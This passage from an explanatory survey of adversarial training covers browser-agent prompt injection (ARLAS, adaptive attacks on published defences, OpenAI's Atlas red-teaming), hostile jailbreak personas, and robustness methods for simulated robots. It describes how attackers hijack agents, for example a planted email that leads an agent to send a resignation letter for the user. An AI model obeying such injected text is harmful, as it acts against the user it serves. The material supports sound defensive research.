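Suppose the agent completes a task in 12 of 16 episodes. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.87, so each success gets an advantage of about 0.58 and each failure about −1.73. Training makes the actions in the successful episodes more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If all 16 episodes end with the same reward, because an attack always works or never works, every advantage is zero and ARLAS discards the episodes, so the agent learns nothing from them.

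To prevent cycling, the agent trains against attackers drawn at random from all earlier rounds. The attacker trains only against the latest agent, so it has to look for new weaknesses instead of reusing tricks that worked only on older versions.

### How much the training helped

The researchers tested ARLAS on browser tasks that it had not used in training. These are the averages over three seeds for Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google:

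| Measure | Original agent | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks under the untrained attacker | 2% | 3% |
| Leaks under the final attacker | 55% | 37% |
| Tasks completed with no attack | 38% | 56% |
| Tasks completed under the final attacker | 15% | 33% |

After fifteen rounds of training, the agent still leaked private data in 37% of episodes against the attacker from the same round. The rate had been 24% after five rounds and 31% after ten, so the attacker was improving faster than the agent. This is a harder test than a fixed list of attacks because the final attacker had adapted to the agent during training. But nobody froze the finished agent and trained a new attacker against it, as Gleave and colleagues did with their wrestlers, so the true worst case is probably higher than 37%.

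In a separate comparison under the same final attacker, an agent trained only to complete tasks leaked in 48% of episodes, one that always faced the latest attacker in 41%, and one trained with the full method in 34%. Without an attack, the agent trained only on tasks completed 59% of them, slightly more than the full method's 56%. The better task performance in the table therefore seems to come mostly from practice at the tasks rather than from training against attacks.

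With a second model, Qwen3 14B, the training did not reduce leaks under the strongest attacker. The final attacker succeeded in 12% of episodes against the original agent and 17% against the trained one, although the trained agent completed more of its tasks. Wang and colleagues point out that this model was already fairly safe before the training.

They also tested both models on AgentDojo, a benchmark with different tools, tasks and prompt injections. The attack success rate fell slightly, from 6.3% to 5.4% for Gemma and from 1.6% to 1.4% for Qwen. The low rates are weak evidence of safety, because the attacks in AgentDojo were not written to defeat these agents.

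### Attackers that adapt to the defence

A defender naturally does better against the attacker it trained with. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains an attacker and a defender together to prevent jailbreaks. It reports some robustness to the training attacker and describes this as expected. An attacker that can study the finished defence and change its approach is a harder test.

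An attacker can adapt even if its own network never changes. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks on Gemini, Google's main family of language models, some of whose tools bring in text from untrusted sources. Wang and colleagues describe this line of work as using one language model to write prompt injections and another to suggest how to revise those that failed. They trained an agent against such an attacker to compare it with ARLAS. When tested against the final ARLAS attacker, which was not used in its training, this agent leaked in 39% of episodes, compared with 34% for an agent trained with the full ARLAS method. On AgentDojo, its training did not reduce successful attacks.

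Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. In each attack, the attacker repeatedly proposes candidate texts, tries them on the defended system, keeps the ones that come closest to working, and uses the results to propose better ones. Depending on the defence, the candidates came from gradients, a language model trained with reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search, or people. For most of the defences, more than 90% of the attacks succeeded.

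Three of the 12 defences used a model trained on examples of attacks. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against one of them, Meta-SecAlign, but the adaptive search reached 96%. The adaptive attack succeeded in every test against StruQ and against Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks. Defences that put a separate detector around the model did little better, and the most resistant detector let through 71% of the attacks.

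People were even better at this than the automated methods. More than 500 people took part in an online competition, and together they broke every defence they were given. The researchers compared the two approaches on a subset of cases. The automated search succeeded in 69% of them, and the participants, as a group, succeeded in all of them. An attacker model that has trained for days may therefore miss something that a person would think of.

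Training against attacks may still be useful despite these results. The three trained defences had learned from attacks that someone had prepared or generated with limited effort. Nasr and colleagues compare this to early work on image classifiers, where training on fixed disturbances also failed. Image classifiers became robust when new disturbances were optimised inside the training loop, but only against the kinds of disturbance used there. ARLAS creates its attacks inside the loop, but it was not among the 12 defences. The study also gave its attackers a great deal of computation, because it tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. A defence that failed may still stop an attacker with little time or skill.

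*SecPO*, which combines adversarial training with a new training objective, reports more encouraging recent results. The most successful of three adaptive attacks worked 13.3% of the time, compared with 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign, a defence that Nasr and colleagues had broken. But the figures come from the new method's developers, and a different attack might do better than the three they chose.

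### Browser agents in public use

OpenAI has used such a loop on its Atlas browser. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker model that learns by reinforcement learning to hijack the browser's agent. Before it commits to an attack, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the agent on the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can then revise the draft and try again several times. This should give it an advantage over real attackers, who can't see the agent's reasoning.

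In one demonstration, the attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against the attacks that currently work, and it released one to all Atlas users in December 2025. It also uses the attacks to improve the monitoring and other safeguards around the model.

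OpenAI gave no attack success rates from before and after this training. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*, a spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections. The company expects that prompt injection, like online scams, will probably never be fully solved.

Anthropic, another AI company, publishes more numbers in its system cards, the reports on safety and capability tests that accompany its models. VentureBeat reports figures from the card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with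 them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have a 99% chance of succeeding within 24 attempts. Some test cases must therefore have been much harder to attack than others.

The card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, shows lower rates. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, these were the success rates, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026):

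| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | not given | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | not given | 20.0% |

This is real progress if it holds up, but the models in the table differ in many ways besides their training against attacks, so we can't tell from it how much that training contributed. Fifteen attempts is also very few for an automated attacker. Nasr and colleagues describe a well-known gradient attack that queries its target 512 times at each of 500 steps.

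### Hostile personas and random rewards

An agent that trains under attack gets both practice with hostile text and a reward for responding well. An experiment in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) helps separate the effects of the two. The attacks were personas, or role descriptions that tell a model to set ethics aside, such as an expert who dismisses moral reasoning as a bias or a scheming character from fiction. Singh put them in the system message, which normally carries the developer's instructions. An attacker who can only plant text on a web page would have less influence.

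The model, Gemma-2-27B, trained by playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or take advantage of each other. In the versions with hostile personas, a persona appeared in a quarter of the episodes. Some versions received a reward for moral behaviour. In one of these, the reward depended on the model's actions in the game, and in another, a second language model scored Gemma's moral reasoning from 0 to 4. The control versions received a random reward between 0 and 4.

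Singh then tested the models on 205 short stories in which they had to choose one of four actions. Each choice had a score between 0 and 1 for harm, deception and similar faults, so a lower score is better. The table shows averages over five seeds:

| Reward in training | Personas in training | Score with no attack | Average rise under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | No | 0.060 | 0.175 |
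| Random | No | 0.058 | 0.177 |
| Random | Yes | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Moral actions | Yes | 0.041 | 0.045 |
| Moral reasoning | Yes | 0.045 | 0.030 |

Practice with hostile personas greatly reduced the damage from the attacks when the reward was moral, but it made almost no difference when the reward was random.

The table doesn't include a model trained with the moral reward but without the personas. Singh tested two such models earlier in the study, on only 30 stories. The attacks raised the untrained model's score by an average of 0.162, and a model rewarded only for its points in the game was about as vulnerable, with a rise of 0.153. The scores of the two models with moral rewards rose by 0.032 and 0.031. The two sets of stories aren't directly comparable, but the moral reward seems to have provided most of the robustness, whether or not training included the personas.

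This also changes how to read the test on held-out personas. Training included a generic fictional schemer but not Varys or Cersei, two named characters from *Game of Thrones*. These are the scores under each persona for the untrained model and for the models rewarded for moral reasoning:

| Persona | Untrained (205 stories) | Moral reward and personas (205 stories) | Moral reward only (30 stories) |
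|---|---|---|---|
| Generic schemer | 0.298 | 0.048 | 0.045 |
| Varys (held out) | 0.280 | 0.167 | 0.125 |
| Cersei (held out) | 0.322 | 0.151 | 0.175 |

Singh concludes from the first two columns of scores that resistance generalised to characters absent from training. But the model in the last column was trained without any personas and did about as well, so training against the generic schemer can't explain much of the resistance. The named characters remained the most effective attack on the trained models.

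Singh also did not check the judge's scores against human moral judgements or test a reward for something systematic but unrelated to morality, such as clear writing. The result for the moral-action reward is especially puzzling, because the model became much more robust even though only 10 of 3,040 recorded responses qualified for the reward. So few qualified because the model already cooperated in over 95% of rounds. Singh acknowledges that some other property of rare rewards could explain part of this improvement. The moral training also lowered accuracy on a separate test of ethical judgement from 78% to about 67%.

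### Hostile text as augmented data

Neither hostile text nor a physical disturbance such as a wet floor comes with a correct response to copy, so the agent learns how to respond only from the reward. Using hostile personas with a random reward was therefore like adding photographs with random labels to a training set. The term "data augmentation" accurately describes the adversary's role in adversarial training, which is to supply situations that ordinary training would seldom produce, but it leaves out the reward, which determines what the agent learns from those situations.

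Attacks during training matter more when the agent can learn little from the reward without them. Singh's judge scored the model's moral reasoning in every episode, so the model could learn from that reward even when nobody attacked it. But an agent that nobody tries to trick will rarely leak a password, so it will rarely receive a penalty for leaking one. In ARLAS, the attacks give the agent chances to learn from that penalty. This may be why the agent trained only on tasks leaked more often than the agents trained under attack, even though it was just as good at the tasks.

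## How the adversary's strength, variety and knowledge shape robustness

An agent learns nothing from attacks that never work or always work, as the episodes that ARLAS discarded illustrate. A developer who simulates attacks therefore has to decide how strong to make them. The developer also chooses how many different attackers to train and how much to let them know about the agent.

### Too weak and too strong

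If a black-hat intruder sends the robot vacuum cleaner down the stairs on 5% of its trips by the short route, that route still averages 9 points, compared with 8 for the walled route, so the robot keeps taking the short one. A robot trained against this intruder is unprepared for one who strikes on 20% of trips. At the other extreme, an intruder who made every trip end in a fall would leave the robot nothing to learn.

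The right attack strength also depends on where the agent is. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to cross a narrow bridge. On open ground, the agent can recover even when the adversary hides almost everything from it. On the bridge, the same attack makes crossing almost impossible, however long the agent trains. A strong attack there is useful if there is another way across, because it teaches the agent to go around. Otherwise, the attack has to be weak enough that the agent can still cross.

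A single limit for the whole episode can't meet both needs. Schott and colleagues instead limit the damage at each step. An attack $\xi$ is $\alpha$-reward-preserving if, for every state $s$ and action $a$,

$$Q_{\xi}(s,a) \;\ge\; Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[Q_{\text{nominal}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big]$$

Each $Q$ is the best return that any policy could still achieve after taking action $a$ in state $s$. $Q_{\text{nominal}}$ is this return with no attack, $Q_{\text{worst}}$ is the return under the worst attack in the budget, and $Q_{\xi}$ is the return under the attack being considered. The number $\alpha$ is the fraction of the gap between the nominal and worst cases that must remain achievable. The adversary may use any attack in its budget when $\alpha = 0$, but only attacks that don't reduce the agent's achievable return when $\alpha = 1$.

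In the route example, suppose the black-hat intruder's budget allows attacks on up to 20% of trips. The short route is then worth 10 with no attacks and 6 in the worst case, while the walled route is always worth 8.

| $\alpha$ | Most frequent attack allowed | Short route is worth | Robot learns to take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% of trips | 6.0 | Walled route |
| 0.3 | 14% | 7.2 | Walled route |
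| 0.7 | 6% | 8.8 | Short route |
| 1 | Never | 10.0 | Short route |

The robot changes its route when $\alpha$ falls below 0.5. Schott and colleagues derive a general condition for such a change. The safer choice is better if its worst-case advantage is more than $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times its disadvantage without an attack, apart from a correction that shrinks with the budget. Here both are 2 points, so the change comes where $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ equals 1, which is at $\alpha = 0.5$. At $\alpha = 0.7$, the walled route would need a worst-case advantage of about 4.7 points.

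The budget still matters. If it let the worst attack make both routes end in a fall, worth −10, the formula would make the short route worth $-10 + 20\alpha$ and the walled one $-10 + 18\alpha$, so the short route would be better at any $\alpha$ above zero. Schott and colleagues prove more generally that if the worst attack destroys all reward everywhere, a reward-preserving attack leaves the agent's ranking of its options unchanged. The agent may learn to recover from disturbances along its usual route, but it has no reason to choose a safer one.

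### Learning how hard to attack

Nobody knows the three $Q$ values for a real robot, so Schott and colleagues estimate them. They replace the best possible policy with a copy of the agent that lags slightly behind it in training, much as PAIRED uses a second agent to estimate the best achievable return. Their attack falsifies observations. The gradient of the agent's own networks gives the direction of the change that most lowers the estimated return, and two additional critics set its size.

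One critic estimates the return if every attack has the same size. It provides the two ends of the gap, the returns with no attack and with maximum-size attacks. The other estimates the return if the present attack has size $\eta$ and later ones follow the $\alpha$ rule. Suppose the first critic estimates a return of 5,000 without an attack and 1,000 under maximum attacks. With $\alpha = 0.7$, the agent must still be able to reach $1{,}000 + 0.7 \times 4{,}000 = 3{,}800$. The adversary considers 40 sizes, each three-quarters of the one before, and finds the largest for which the second critic estimates a return of at least 3,800. That size might be 0.28 for a robot running steadily and 0.05 for one about to stumble.

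The adversary then draws the actual size at random, usually below this value but occasionally above it. This gives the critics examples of every size, without which their estimates for the sizes the adversary avoids would become unreliable. The random draw also makes the typical attack milder than one would expect from $\alpha$, but a developer can offset this by choosing a lower $\alpha$.

Schott and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah, starting from an agent that could already run. The maximum size was 0.5, measured as the straight-line distance between the true and false observations. This equals a change of about 0.12 in each of the robot's 17 readings if spread evenly. They trained agents with values of $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 1 and tested them against attacks of size up to 0.2. All the agents kept a high score when nothing disturbed them. Under attacks of size 0.2, those trained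 with $\alpha$ between about 0.5 and 0.8 did best, and the agent with $\alpha = 0.7$ was best over the whole range of attack sizes.

For comparison, other agents trained with attacks of one fixed size. Each was robust mainly near that size, and training with large fixed sizes ruined performance even without an attack. Agents trained with sizes drawn at random from a range were more broadly robust, but still scored below the one trained with $\alpha = 0.7$.

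These results support the idea that attack strength should adapt to the situation, but they come from one simulated body and one kind of attack. The tests used the same gradient method as the training, and Schott and colleagues chose 0.7 using the same range of attack sizes they then used to compare it with the other methods. They leave experiments on altered physics to future work.

### The cost when nobody attacks

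Robust training can lower an agent's score in normal use. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, attacked one ordinary HalfCheetah agent and five that other researchers had trained to withstand false observations. The last column gives each agent's lowest average score under random noise and five learned attacks:

| Training | No attack | Lowest score under attack |
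|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 7,117 | 0 |
| ATLA (learned adversary) | 5,417 | 1,696 |
| Steadiness penalty | 3,632 | 2,984 |
| ATLA with memory and steadiness penalty | 6,157 | 4,170 |
| RADIAL | 4,724 | 1,641 |
| WocaR | 6,032 | 3,734 |

Without an attack, every defended agent scored lower than the ordinary agent, by 13% to 49%. The agent with only a steadiness penalty lost the smallest share of its own score under attack, but its score was so low to begin with that two other agents still scored higher under attack. Percentage loss alone can therefore make a slow, cautious agent look like the best choice.

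On Hopper, however, four of the five defended agents scored higher than the ordinary one when there was no attack. The scores of three of those four also varied much less from episode to episode, which suggests that the ordinary agent was unsteady even without an attack and that the defences made it steadier.

Whether the defence is worth the lower score in unattacked episodes depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose a share $q$ of HalfCheetah episodes come under the worst attack. The ordinary agent then averages $7{,}117(1-q)$, and the defended agent, which has memory, averages $6{,}157 - 1{,}987q$. The defended agent is better once $q$ exceeds about 19%. Below that, a developer who cares only about the average would do better without the defence, but a developer whose robot could injure someone would also care about how badly it performs under attack.

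*Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024) addresses this loss of performance under weak or no attack by using non-dominated policies. A policy is dominated if another does at least as well in every situation and better in at least one. In the two columns above, the agent with memory dominates the four other defended agents, so a developer could discard them. It does not dominate the ordinary agent, which does better without an attack. The developer can keep both and use each where it is stronger.

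The robot then has to work out which situation it is in. It could try both policies and favour whichever has scored higher recently, but under the worst attack, one episode with the ordinary policy would score 4,170 points lower than one with the defended policy. An attacker could also wait to attack until the robot had settled on the ordinary policy. Havens and colleagues' switching agent had a similar problem because it could detect an attack only after getting some poor results.

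### Why one adversary may not be enough

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) explains the case for variety with the example of a robot learning to walk east while an adversary controls a side wind. The robot learns to lean into the wind, like the earlier walking robot whose adversary pushed from one side. When the wind stops, the robot still leans and may fall over.

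Making the adversary's actions random doesn't solve this. Neural-network adversaries for robots usually draw each action from a bell curve around an average that the network sets. If the curve is narrow, the robot can lean against the average gust. If it is wide and centred on zero, the gusts mostly cancel. Suppose each gust moves the robot 1 centimetre. A hundred gusts from the same side move it a metre, while a hundred from random sides typically leave it only about 10 centimetres off course. The robot therefore never encounters a strong wind that could start from either side and then keep blowing from there.

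A group of adversaries can supply that experience. Vinitsky and colleagues' method is RAP, which also appeared in the quadrotor, pole-balancing and StarCraft comparisons. It starts $n$ adversaries from different random weights and picks one at random for each episode. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu_1,\dots,\nu_n}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\pi,\nu_i)$$

where $J(\pi,\nu_i)$ is the agent's expected return against adversary $i$. Each adversary learns only from the episodes in which it took part. If the robot begins to lean against a north wind, an adversary that blows from the south earns more, and eventually the robot has to walk in a way that copes with both.

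This objective doesn't reward the adversaries for being different. Vinitsky and colleagues rely on random starting weights and the randomness of learning to make them differ, and they expect the adversaries to become identical if the agent has only one weakness. BATPAL's severity bands are a more direct way to keep attackers different. A larger group also leaves less practice for each adversary. With a fixed number of episodes, each of ten adversaries gets only a tenth of the practice that a single adversary would.

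Vinitsky and colleagues report that training against a single adversary did not consistently make agents more robust on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant, and that new adversaries could easily exploit the resulting agents. Agents trained against a population of adversaries were more robust on all three bodies. Although the population only altered the agents' actions, they did about as well as agents trained with domain randomisation on the same ranges of mass and friction that the researchers used to tune the methods.

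### Training on the worst few

RAP gives every adversary equal weight, so the agent may train mostly against opponents it can already beat. Max-min training can instead concentrate on one extreme and unlikely attack. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* proposes a compromise called ROLAH, in which the agent maximises its average return against the $k$ most harmful adversaries in a group. The experiments used a group of ten with $k = 3$.

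In each round, the developer runs the agent against all ten adversaries, ranks them by the damage they do, and updates only the three most damaging. The developer then ranks all ten again and trains the agent on episodes with the three that are now most damaging.

The paper also analyses how many adversaries a developer would need if the adversaries were fixed instead of learning. If each randomly drawn adversary has a 10% chance of being nearly as harmful as the worst one, 29 draws give a 95% chance of including at least one that harmful, while ten draws give only 65%. In practice nobody knows how likely a random draw is to be that harmful, which is one reason the adversaries in ROLAH learn. The paper's other result, for adversaries chosen to be clearly different from each other, is less helpful than the paper suggests, because it gives a minimum size for such a group and doesn't show that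 a small group is enough.

The table gives each finished agent's return under the most damaging attackers trained against it, on a scale where higher is better:

| Body | No adversary | One adversary (RARL) | Average of ten (RAP) | Worst three of ten (ROLAH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Walker2D | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

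RAP's population helps much less consistently here than in Vinitsky and colleagues' own experiments. On Walker2D, RAP gave no protection and cut the undisturbed return from 0.85 to 0.43. The agents in the table learned with trust region policy optimisation. When the researchers repeated the experiment with PPO, RAP's undisturbed return on Walker2D was a normal 0.90. With PPO on Hopper, training against a single adversary worked as well against the new attackers as ROLAH (0.88 and 0.87), while RAP scored only 0.68. ROLAH's lead held on the other two bodies, so training against the worst few adversaries seems to help more reliably than having many.

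A further test on Hopper compared updating only the worst three adversaries with updating all ten:

| Test | Update all ten | Update worst three |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Random noise on actions | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Newly trained attacker | 0.63 | 0.84 |

The agent from the version that updated all ten adversaries did badly even against the worst member of its own group. The paper treats this as support for concentrating on the worst adversaries. Another possible reason is that the seven adversaries not updated in each round keep their old strategies. If the agent forgets how to handle one of them, that adversary moves up the ranking and the agent has to train against it again. When all ten change in every round, the old strategies can disappear, as they did in the wind-farm arms race. The test covered only one body, so we can't tell from it how general the advantage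 is.

### What the adversary can see

During training, the developer controls both networks and can easily give the adversary access to the agent's internals. *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (Casper, Killian and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this access helps. Most white-box attacks use the agent's gradients to calculate changes to its observations. The adversaries in this paper instead receive information from the agent's network as an additional observation, such as the probabilities of the agent's next actions, its estimate of its future return, and the activations of its inner layers.

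White-box access, which lets an adversary see its target's inner layers, made a large difference when the adversary had to beat a frozen agent. In a simulated football game, Casper and colleagues trained adversaries against 20 frozen agents for 50 million steps. White-box adversaries did as well after 5 million steps as black-box adversaries did after 50 million, and they finished with higher scores. In a second experiment, adversaries altered the inner activity of GPT-2, an early language model, to make it write abusive text. White-box adversaries learned faster, but after 150,000 steps both kinds did about equally well.

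Casper and colleagues then used such adversaries to train more robust agents on HalfCheetah. Each agent trained for 2.5 million steps without an adversary, with black-box adversaries, or with white-box adversaries that observed its planned actions and its last hidden layer. In the two adversarial versions, three adversaries took turns altering the agent's actions. The researchers trained 50 agents of each kind and kept the 25 with the best final scores.

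White-box access brought no visible benefit over black-box access. Agents trained with white-box adversaries, with black-box adversaries and without an adversary scored about the same when nothing disturbed them. Across 64 combinations of friction and mass, the white-box group did no better than the black-box group. It did beat the group trained without an adversary, with a one-sided p-value of 0.036, which means a lead at least this large would arise by chance less than 4% of the time if the training made no difference. This is modest evidence, and it doesn't show how reliably the training works because the researchers discarded the weaker half of the agents.

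There are several possible reasons why the stronger attacker did not produce a stronger defender. The inner layers of an agent in training change with every update, so the adversary has to keep relearning how to read them, whereas a frozen agent's layers keep their meaning. HalfCheetah may also be simple enough for a black-box adversary to find the important weaknesses. Finally, the tests changed only friction and mass and did not include a white-box attacker, the threat this training would most plausibly prepare an agent for. For now, the results give developers more reason to use white-box adversaries for finding weaknesses than for training.

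### How to test a finished policy

The agent's score during adversarial training is a poor measure of its robustness. As Vinitsky and colleagues point out, a high score may only mean that the adversary was weak, and a low one may only mean that the agent was. A better test compares several agents against several attackers. In this invented example, each row is an agent and each column a test:

| Trained against | No attack | Pushes | False readings | New attacker |
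|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Pushes | 95 | 90 | 35 | 30 |
| False readings | 85 | 45 | 80 | 25 |
| Both | 90 | 80 | 70 | 55 |

The agent trained against pushes scores 90 against pushes, which mainly shows that it learned what it practised. It scores 35 under false readings, so little of that robustness carries over. The "no attack" column shows how much each kind of training lowers performance in normal use. If every agent scored well against some attack, the developer would learn little from that column, because the attacker might be weak.

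The last column matters most for a developer who worries about a real hacker. To fill it in, the developer freezes each finished agent and trains an attacker against it from scratch, with the same budget for every agent. A single attacker may fail through bad luck, so the developer should train several and report the agent's lowest score. Zheng and colleagues note that a real attacker can also train several and use the best one. The tests should also cover several attack strengths, because the HalfCheetah agents trained with one attack size were robust mainly near that size.

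A developer who uses these results to choose a budget or a number of adversaries needs a separate set of tests for the final score. Vinitsky and colleagues chose their settings on one set of mass and friction values, then trained each method with ten random seeds and tested the agents on eight held-out combinations.

### When the test attacker is too weak

A newly trained attacker can still miss a weakness. Most learned attackers explore by adding random noise to their own actions, so they may settle for the first strategy that does some harm. Zheng and colleagues' method, IMAP, rewards the attacker for exploring as well as for doing damage:

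$$J_{\text{IMAP}} = J_{\text{attack}} + \tau\, J_{\text{explore}}$$

$J_{\text{attack}}$ measures the harm to the agent, $J_{\text{explore}}$ is the exploration bonus, and $\tau$ sets its weight. IMAP has four versions, each with a different bonus:

- **State coverage** rewards the attacker for spreading its visits evenly over many situations.
- **Policy coverage** rewards it for reaching situations that none of its earlier versions reached often.
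- **Risk** rewards it for luring the agent towards a chosen bad state, by default the starting position.
- **Divergence** rewards it for acting differently from its own past versions.

A bonus can also distract the attacker from its real aim, so an optional correction starts $\tau$ at 1 and lowers it whenever an update makes the attack less harmful. The attacker cannot see the agent's network or training reward and learns only from whether the agent succeeds at its task, for example by running far enough.

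Liang and colleagues' scores for WocaR came from their own tests. Zheng and colleagues attacked publicly released WocaR agents with small false observations and obtained these average scores over 300 episodes:

| Test | Hopper | Walker2D | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3,616 | 4,156 | 6,032 |
| Random noise | 3,633 | 4,244 | 5,969 |
| SA-RL, an earlier learned attack | 1,850 | 2,871 | 4,257 |
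| Least harmful version of IMAP | 2,917 | 3,178 | 4,782 |
| Most harmful version of IMAP | 1,646 | 2,740 | 3,734 |

The most harmful version of IMAP cut the scores by 54%, 34% and 38%. (The paper's abstract mentions four tasks, but its results cover WocaR agents on only these three.) A developer who tested with random noise would have concluded that the agents were almost perfectly robust. In the paper's illustration, SA-RL failed to make the Walker2D agent fall or slow down, while IMAP made it lean forward and fall.

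However, SA-RL already caused most of the damage shown in the table. IMAP's additional advantage is also uncertain, because the last row takes the best of four attempts, while SA-RL had only one. Even if all the attackers were equally good, the lowest of four results would usually be lower than a single result.

The choice of attacker can change which defence looks best. Under the SA-RL attack on HalfCheetah, WocaR scored 4,257, compared with 4,170 for ATLA with memory and a steadiness penalty. Under the state-coverage version of IMAP, WocaR's score fell to 3,734, while the ATLA agent never scored below 4,170 in any of the tests.

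The lowest score reported for the same agent also varies between papers. An ordinary Hopper agent that scored 3,167 without an attack fell as low as 636 in the study that introduced SA-RL, 160 in Liang and colleagues' tests and 80 in Zheng and colleagues' tests. Liang and colleagues reported a lowest score of 2,390 for their WocaR Hopper agent, 45% more than the 1,646 later found in IMAP's tests. The papers appear to have tested the same agents, since the undisturbed scores match, so the later researchers probably just found better attacks.

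IMAP's clearest advantage came in tasks where the attacker is rewarded only for the final outcome and so gets little guidance. In one version of Walker2D, an ordinary agent scored 0.95 without an attack, 0.85 under SA-RL and −0.04 under the risk version of IMAP. In a HalfCheetah task of the same kind, the risk version had no effect, but the policy-coverage version reduced the score from 0.98 to 0.04. A developer who tried only the risk version would have thought the agent safe. Zheng and colleagues recommend starting with policy coverage, which did best on average, and then trying the others.

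They also tested IMAP in You Shall Not Pass, the game in which Gleave and colleagues' adversary won by lying on the ground. IMAP's blocker won 84% of games, compared with 60% for their rerun of Gleave and colleagues' method. Gleave and colleagues had reported 86%, so the rerun may have been a weak baseline. New attacks need the same scrutiny as new defences, because a weak comparison can make either look stronger than it is.
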